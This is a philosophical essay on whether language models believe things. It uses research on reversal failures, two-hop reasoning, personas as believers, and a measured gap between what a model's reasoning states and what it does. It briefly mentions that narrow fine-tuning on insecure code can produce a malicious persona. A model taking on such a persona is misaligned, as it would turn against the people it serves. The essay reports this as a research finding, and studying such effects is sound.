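Accuracy improved when the models were trained to fill in hidden parts of the sentences. On the facts about invented celebrities, it reached 45 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and 86 per cent for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions at once. It fell back to zero when the training never hid the name the test asked for, so the models needed practice in producing that kind of entity from the rest of the sentence.

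*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures (2026)* also traces the problem to word order. It finds that models can understand what an inverse relation means and still fail at reversal, and that training on both orders largely removes the failure. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that seeing *other* facts in both orders isn't enough. But their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so their study doesn't show how often the strongest current assistants fail this way. Those assistants have probably read most well-known facts in both orders.

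These failures are examples of fragmentation only if the model holds the fact but can't retrieve it in the reverse direction. There is some evidence that it does. *Delving into the Reversal Curse (2024)* found that models could get "B is A" right in multiple-choice questions that contained both names. Similarly, someone with an ordinary phone book can't look up a number to find its owner, but can look up each of four suggested names and see which one has that number.

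Without such suggestions, repeated attempts don't help. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute (2026)* reports that fine-tuned models failed completely on strict reversals even with many tries. Training them to reason before answering helped somewhat, perhaps because they could then propose candidates and check them. Putting the fact in the prompt worked best.

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the activations of the models that had learned to reverse facts. If these models had a single representation of each fact, the activations for its two directions should have been unusually similar, but they were far apart. A probe also couldn't reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact, even a quite unrelated one in Gemma's case. This suggests that the training had added a second entry for each fact, though the probe could detect only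 linear patterns and might have missed a more complicated connection.

Before the extra training, then, the model probably held the fact only as a phone book holds the name belonging to a number, where it is present but hard to look up. Similarly, the museum assistant may have the closing day stored under the museum's name, so it could easily miss the problem if it starts with an empty Tuesday and looks for something to fill it. But this can't fully explain the error, because once the assistant has written "museum" in the Tuesday slot, it has the name from which it can normally retrieve the closing day.

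### Whose belief it is

If the user asks about Tuesdays in one conversation and requests the plan in another, there may be two believers instead of one divided believer. The obvious candidate for a single believer is the model, since both conversations use the same weights. Chalmers rejects it for three reasons, set out in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026): a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it.

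The hardware is no better, because consecutive replies may come from servers in New York and Texas, and a single chip can process many conversations at once. Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation's history from the previous one. Chalmers describes this link as roughly a memory relation in a passage that Congdon quotes.

On this view, the reply and the plan came from different quasi-agents. But the quasi-agent that wrote the plan would also have said "closed" if the user had asked. If quasi-beliefs depend on what a system would say as well as what it does say, then this quasi-agent is disposed to state the fact but not to use it. So even if each conversation has its own believer, the whole access table still applies to each of them.

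Beckmann and Butlin think there are three serious candidates. The first is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of hardware. The other two involve personas, which are stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Developers train models to take on the persona of a helpful assistant, and researchers have also found a malicious persona that can appear when they train a model on a task as narrow as writing insecure code. The second candidate, the instance-persona, is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. The third, the model-persona, is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces a persona's behaviour in every conversation where it appears.

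The number of believers behind the reply and the plan depends on the view:

| View of the believer | Separate conversations, same model and persona | One conversation, but another model writes the plan | One conversation, but another persona writes the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread (Chalmers) | Two | One | One |
| Virtual instance | Two | Two | One |
| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
| Model-persona | One | Two | Two |

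The disagreement about a change of model comes from how models keep track of a conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores some of its activations and uses them later. A different model can't use these, so it has to process the transcript again with its own weights. In the rhyming experiment, for example, Claude was going to end the line with "rabbit", but a new model that took over after "His hunger" might settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin think that when belief-like and intention-like states are all replaced in this way, the result is best described as a new mind.

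The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a lasting believer exists even when the model stays the same, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues against him. Beckmann and Butlin point to the stored activations as another connection. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after a hundred tokens draws on their stored activations through 64,000 separate links.

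They also tested whether these links help to maintain a persona. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had started describing itself as conscious, and shifted its stored activations towards the helpful assistant, but only at the model's own tokens. When they asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. The experiment was small and used only one model, but it is evidence that the parts of a conversation are connected in a way that two separate conversations are not.

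Separate conversations about the museum involve one believer with a divided mind only on the model-persona view. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar problem, in which two users might tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, and it would then believe P in one conversation and not-P in the other. They reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs. That reply doesn't cover the museum case, because neither user supplied any information about the closing day. The persona had the same stored fact in both conversations, and only the requests differed. A defender of the model-persona view would need something like an access table to explain the result.

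A persona may be one of the conditions in such a table. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model treats a claim as true depends on the active persona. Simple role-play seems to have less effect. Asking for the itinerary in a pirate's voice would probably not change the model's information about the museum. The model-persona view also needs personas to have boundaries sharp enough for us to recognise the same one in another conversation, and the evidence for such boundaries is still partial.

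### When two fragments explain something

One could attribute any inconsistency to two fragments. Slocum and colleagues' model used the false law of gravity in physics problems but called it false in a critique, so we could say that one fragment contained the false law and another the true one. One could also assign the conflicting beliefs to different believers. Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. If each token had its own believer, no believer would last long enough to contradict itself, and attributing beliefs would no longer help us predict anything.

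The museum tests show how easy it is to find fragments once the results are known. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to sort the twenty inferences and plans into two labelled groups, and one of them will match the successes and failures perfectly, whatever they were.

Elga and Rayo recognise that a table with too many rows would be a "mere listing" of specific dispositions. They want the conditions to be fine enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. This rules out a separate row for each request, but still allows a simple grouping that happens to fit twenty old results. The conditions therefore also have to be stated in advance, in terms that let somebody else sort new requests without seeing the answers.

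Suppose a researcher had predicted before the tests that the assistant would succeed exactly when a request mentioned opening times. There are 120 ways to choose seven inferences out of ten and 45 ways to choose two plans out of ten. If the successes had been random within each group, the chance of the predicted pattern would have been 1 in 120 × 45, or 1 in 5,400. A researcher who noticed the pattern only afterwards can't use this figure and needs to test the pattern on new requests.

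They could ask for ten more plans with opening times and ten without. Ten good plans in the first group and none in the second would support the table, while two good plans in each would count heavily against it. A harder test would use a task that nobody considered when drawing up the table, such as checking a friend's itinerary. If the table is right, the assistant will object to the Tuesday visit only if the friend's message mentions opening times. The reversal experiments meet this standard, since the researchers chose the direction of the questions beforehand and models kept failing on new sets of facts.

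Proposed fragments can also fail such a test. If the models had used one degree of belief for reports and an unrelated one for decisions, the second hidden number that Smolin and Wilder tried should have improved their predictions, but it didn't.

Smolin and Wilder suggest comparing candidate believers in a similar way, as they did with separate reasoning runs of one model. In the museum example, researchers could infer a degree of belief from the replies in one conversation and use it to predict the plan in another. If this worked as well as using replies from the same conversation as the plan, there would be little reason to count two believers. If both predictions failed in the same way, with confident replies followed by plans to visit on Tuesday, adding a second believer wouldn't explain the failure.

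## The third answer: the model believes it and fails to apply it

Suppose the travel assistant writes out its reasoning before it plans a trip. It notes that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and that the third day is a Tuesday, but then schedules the museum for that day. Fragmentation can't easily explain this mistake, because the assistant has just written down the information it needs. Another possible explanation is that the assistant believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays but fails to apply the belief. This would be a competence failure, in which a separate ability, such as planning or inference, is missing or blocked.

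People often fail to apply what they believe. A guest who knows that his host is allergic to nuts may still bring a walnut cake, and we'd normally call him careless before deciding that he didn't believe the host was allergic.

### Why a belief doesn't apply itself

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion. It agrees that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise readily grants this and has him write it in his notebook. But it now accepts three premises and still not the conclusion, so Achilles needs it to grant that if these three are true, the conclusion must be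 true. Months later he has written down a thousand and one steps and has millions to go.

The assistant's developers could get into the same trouble if they added "never schedule a visit for a day when the place is closed" to its standing instructions. The rule could well help, but only because the model can already turn such sentences into plans. It is one more sentence in the prompt, and the assistant still has to apply it to the third day. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* reports that the philosopher Peter Winch drew a similar lesson from the dialogue. He held that learning to infer means learning to do something, as well as learning how propositions are related.

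So an ability to infer can fail while the beliefs it works on remain. But Carroll's story doesn't show that there could be beliefs without any such ability. The Tortoise reasons well everywhere else, and sees at once that each new premise is another conditional that somebody could doubt. Achilles's notebook contains the same premises but has no ability to infer anything from them, and nobody thinks the notebook believes them.

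### Masks and excuses

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner explain that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence. A model may pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, because its training data contained similar questions, or it may have the ability and fail for an unrelated reason.

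An obstacle can also mask a disposition without removing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if the foam keeps it from breaking. Anyone who says this about the assistant has to identify the obstacle and say what the assistant would do without it.

The claim that a model believes something but fails to apply it is credible only if we can identify the obstacle without pointing to the failure it is supposed to explain. "It has trouble applying the closing day" only restates that the assistant planned a museum visit for Tuesday, when the museum is closed. "It loses track of constraints when a request contains more than five" is a better explanation because we can test it on requests that have nothing to do with museums, such as those involving train times and budgets.

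The assistant must also use the belief once the obstacle is removed. If it failed because the request had too many constraints, it should avoid Tuesday when the user asks only for a museum visit and a lunch. But the new request must not supply the answer, because even an assistant with no information about the museum would produce a good plan if told "Don't send me to the museum on Tuesday."

Finally, the same failure should occur when the fact is in the prompt. Suppose the user pastes the museum's opening hours above the request, and the assistant still schedules the visit for Tuesday in eight plans out of ten. Then its failures with the remembered fact are little evidence about whether it had the belief. If it avoids Tuesday in all ten plans, it can plan around a closing day, and the problem must involve what it remembers.

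That last result would point to a failure of recall, which is a weaker excuse than a failure of application. An assistant that brings up the closing day while planning and then makes a mistake with it has done part of what a believer does, while one that retrieves the fact only when asked has not. We forgive people for occasionally forgetting things, and we should do the same for an assistant. But an assistant that regularly fails to recall the closing day when it plans doesn't meet the use criterion, even if it would apply the fact correctly once it recalled it.

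### Combining two known facts

To avoid the mistake, the assistant has to combine two facts, that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and that the third day is a Tuesday. Researchers study this ability with "two-hop" questions, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the "bridge") and from him to Yoko Ono.

A right answer about famous people proves little, because the model may have read the answer somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about invented people. The models learned separately, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 such pairs, the training also included a question combining the two facts, so that the models could learn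 to answer questions of that kind. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the separate facts.

The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. When they could reason in writing, they usually worked out where Russ's spouse was born, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could inspect the probabilities in two of the models and found that the right city was about as improbable as a city picked at random from the other answers.

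This is good evidence of a competence failure. The model fails for lack of room to write, which has nothing to do with spouses or cities, and giving it that room lets it use the facts without any change to its weights. The comparison with facts in the prompt supports this explanation less well. Llama 3 8B answered some combined questions immediately when both facts were in the prompt, even among ten unrelated pairs. It could therefore combine some facts, but it seems to have trouble combining those it has to retrieve from its weights.

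Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to represent Hay in a form suited to producing the name, but not to looking up where Hay was born. Once the model has written "Hay", it can use the name in the text to start a new lookup. Because the network processes a prompt layer by layer and can't go back, they also considered whether it had stored the two facts in the wrong order. But training the first facts into earlier layers and the second into later ones didn't help. Using a real fact as the second one did. For instance, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes answer questions about that language's creator or release year. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required both facts without writing anything first.

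Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, identified an obstacle inside a small eight-layer network that they trained from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The network learned every fact on its own, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared in the training examples that combined two facts. It eventually became good at new combinations whose second fact came from the other 95 per cent, but stayed near chance when the second fact came from the 5 per cent.

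The network had identified the bridge by the fifth layer, and the later layers had to look up a fact about it. But on single-fact questions the earlier layers had found the answer, so the later ones had mostly learned to turn an answer into output. When Zhang and colleagues had the network run the same layers twice, it could look up the second fact as it had the first. Accuracy then rose to 97 per cent on combinations with a reserved second fact, and to 84 per cent when both facts were reserved.

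Running the layers twice isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that an ordinary looped network answered almost none of their questions. None of the bridges in these questions had appeared in a training example that combined facts. They then designed networks that pass the bridge to the second round as a word. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When Zhang and Chen trained their design to predict every token, as developers do with language models, accuracy rose and then declined. The network could still recall both facts, but it got worse at the second step.

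Ordinary models show the same gap between single and combined facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that could name someone's friend and give that friend's birthday, but almost always failed when asked for "the birthday of X's friend" about people in the held-out group. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters knew nearly all the individual facts in 20 chains but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. They typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. That answer uses the fact about Hamlet but not the one about Denmark.

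Larger models are much better at combining facts when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to recall them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with written reasoning switched off, could combine up to three facts from the prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. From memory, they combined two facts only 37 to 64 per cent of the time and four facts at most 12 per cent of the time, although they had learned every fact. A general weakness at inference therefore can't explain why they often fail to combine two remembered facts.

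Some models have this weakness. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test whose prompt contains three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best 8-billion-parameter models in the study were right only about 50 per cent of the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. If one of these models failed to combine two remembered facts, we couldn't conclude much about whether it believed them.

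The limits also depend on the material. On artificial graphs, the larger models in *ImplicitHop* almost always named a neighbour of the starting point, but named a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that the best models can reliably follow five or six steps on its own benchmark without written reasoning. An assistant built on such a model may be able to combine two facts without difficulty, so its developers should measure this ability before they attribute a bad plan to a lack of it.

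The travel assistant needs one fact from memory and one from the prompt. If it sends visitors to the closed museum only when it has to produce the plan immediately, a failure to apply what it believes is a good explanation. That explanation doesn't work if the assistant has already written down both facts.

### Right reasoning followed by the wrong choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that a model often wrote down the right basis for a choice and then chose something else. In their game, a player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons to press and tries to earn as much as possible. Each button pays out a random amount that varies around its own average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing only the button that has done best so far is risky, because an untried button may be better.

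A well-known algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), deals with this by giving each button a score. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger the less often the player has pressed that button. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, compute the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 presses each. The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written workings, but when the workings were right, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases (the paper's introduction says 64), it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

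The model had written the right scores just before it chose, so it hadn't failed to recall them. Schmied and colleagues attribute the failure to greediness, a tendency to stick with the best option found so far. They have separate evidence of this from ordinary games with ten buttons, in which the model tried only 65 per cent of the buttons on average and mostly stopped trying new ones after the first ten presses. Without written reasoning, it tried about 25 per cent.

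It is harder to show that the model would act on its belief if it weren't greedy. When each game began with one press of every button, the model came close to the algorithm's results. But a greedy player and the algorithm agree more often after that start, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had started acting on its scores. The researchers also trained the 2B version on the rewards it earned, which increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 per cent. This suggests that training can reduce greediness, though it is better evidence about the retrained model than about what the original one believed.

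This answer also leaves open which belief the model failed to apply. "Orange has the highest score" is a different claim from "orange is the button to press". Gemma could have done the arithmetic correctly without reaching the second claim, even though its instructions told it to act on the scores. It would then be like the Tortoise, who has the premises and the rule written down but doesn't draw the conclusion. Gemma might also have been aiming for a quick payout, regardless of the instructions.

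Gemma 2 is small and old by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues didn't test frontier models. Their result shows that a model can write a correct rationale and then not follow it, but it doesn't show how often current assistants do this.

### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify mismatches of this kind. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a text maze on a nine-by-nine grid. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole maze and was told whether it had the key. It reasoned in writing, then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions in total.

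To estimate what the model took its situation to be, they trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together the readings give a probability q(s) to each possible situation s. To estimate what the model wanted, they looked for values g that would best account for its moves, so that the situations it tended to move into got high values. If T(s, a) is the situation that results from move a in situation s, the belief-action gap is

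R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where E is the average over all situations, weighted by q(s). The first term is the expected value of the best available move, and the second is the expected value of the move that the model made. In an example that the researchers made up, moving up is worth 3.95 and the model moves right, which is worth 2.47. The gap is 1.48. If the model had moved up, it would have been zero.

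They calculated the gap for the move the model made when forced to answer at once, and again for the move it made after reasoning.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Expected gain from learning the exact situation before moving | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty in the decoded situation (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

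After reasoning, the model's moves were closer to those implied by the decoded information, although that information was less precise. The probes identified the exact position in 34.8 per cent of held-out cases before reasoning but only 13.1 per cent after it. If the model had moved badly because it had poor information about the maze, we would expect its moves to improve as that information became more precise. The result fits the third answer better, since the model could have had the information all along and needed the reasoning to apply it. But precision may have fallen because the model had usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning and no longer needed its position in the activations that the probes read.

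The most direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked in a separate run whether the cell in that direction was a wall, the model correctly said yes. This closely resembles the museum case, except that the wall was drawn in the prompt when the model failed. Okcu and colleagues picked the three cases from a small set that was mostly failures, and they call them illustrative. The separate question may also have led the model to work out something it hadn't when it moved. Still, the model generally knew where the walls were, correctly answering 93.9 per cent of the questions about them in 33 situations from the set the researchers used to study failures.

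They also interrupted the model during its reasoning to see which move it preferred and what it said about the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions they examined this way, but an answer about the walls, the key or the door changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, at the same time in only 14 of these cases. The model switched from a good move to a worse one 161 times, and all its answers stayed correct in 66 of them. Its choices could evidently get worse while it still stated the relevant facts.

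The researchers next tried to change the model's choices by adding to its reasoning the claim that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, and switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even if that probability was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers chose activations from which a probe could read fairly well how firmly the model had decided, and shifted them in a direction associated with a particular move. The model made that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as when they shifted the activations equally far in a random direction. Replacing the activations for up to twelve tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8 per cent of cases. These edits targeted the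 model's choice of move, so they don't test whether it used its information about the walls. Okcu and colleagues also point out that other edits might work.

The gap depends on estimates of the model's aims and beliefs, and both are uncertain. The fitted values predicted only 29.2 per cent of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. A "best move" calculated from these values may not be the best one for the model's actual aims, so a large gap may reflect a bad estimate of those aims. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap could come from the better fit. The estimate of the model's beliefs comes from probes, which can read information that the model doesn't use.

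A further result suggests that the model used its information poorly when choosing moves. In a separate experiment with a maze of four rooms, the researchers fitted values to the best possible moves, using the same activations. These values predicted the best move 96 per cent of the time, whereas values fitted to the model's actual moves predicted those only 45.4 per cent of the time. The activations contained enough information to rank the moves correctly, but the model often moved differently. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

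### Whether this answer can excuse anything

A loudspeaker that announces "the museum is closed on Tuesdays" never plans around the closing day either. Someone could still credit it with the belief by saying that it only lacks the ability to plan. If the third answer allows this, the use criterion would be useless, because no failure could count against attributing a belief.

The loudspeaker fails the requirement that removing the obstacle restores the use. We could connect it to a planning program, but the program would then be doing the planning. The comparison with facts in the prompt rules out more plausible cases. Slocum and colleagues edited the Fibonacci story into a model, which didn't use it when giving advice. The unedited model applied the story when it was in the prompt, so the edited model's failure can't be explained by the difficulty of such inferences.

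People who claim that the assistant holds a belief but fails to apply it can keep proposing new obstacles. If they blame long itineraries and the assistant does just as badly on short ones, they may blame the number of museums next. But each proposal implies a prediction about how the assistant will handle new requests, and people whose predictions keep failing are left without an explanation for why the assistant doesn't apply the belief.

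Dispositionalists have a deeper objection, that if an obstacle is permanent and inside the system, the system lacks the disposition. Suppose the makers of a glass mix a tough resin into it, so that it never shatters however hard anyone throws it. That glass isn't fragile, so we wouldn't call it a fragile glass with a permanent mask. In the same way, if a model's weights never let the closing day affect a plan, the model isn't disposed to plan around that day, even if we call the cause an obstacle.

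The objection doesn't apply to the models that Balesni and colleagues trained. Those models combined the facts whenever they could write before answering, without any change to their weights. They had the disposition all along, and the instruction to answer at once kept it from showing, much as packing foam keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

The third answer applies better to the network that Zhang and colleagues trained. That network could use the reserved facts as the second step of an inference only after they changed its design or gave its later layers extra training. But even the original network learned to use reserved facts as the first step when the second was a fact it had practised combining, so the obstacle blocked only one kind of use. A dispositionalist should therefore say that the network had some of a believer's dispositions, which is the second answer.

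Permanence also matters less than the objection suggests. Even if the paralysed woman who sees rain through the window never recovers, we would still say she believes it is raining. She expects the streets to be wet and would be surprised if her visitor arrived dry. Her belief affects much of what she thinks, though it can't affect what she does. If a model had a permanent obstacle to planning but drew the right conclusions about the museum's opening days, weekly visitors and staffing, we would have a similar reason to say it believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays.

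The assistant that wrote down both facts and then chose Tuesday needs a different excuse, perhaps a habit like Gemma's greediness, such as always leaving the museum until the last day of a trip. A tester could check for the habit by changing the trip to run from Monday to Wednesday and seeing whether the assistant moves the museum to Wednesday. The tester could then take away the familiar itinerary by asking the assistant to choose a day for each sight separately, in alphabetical order. If it now avoids Tuesday for the museum, the excuse holds. If it still chooses Tuesday, and does so just as often when the tester deletes its note about the closing day, then the note has no effect on its plans and the habit has no disposition to mask.
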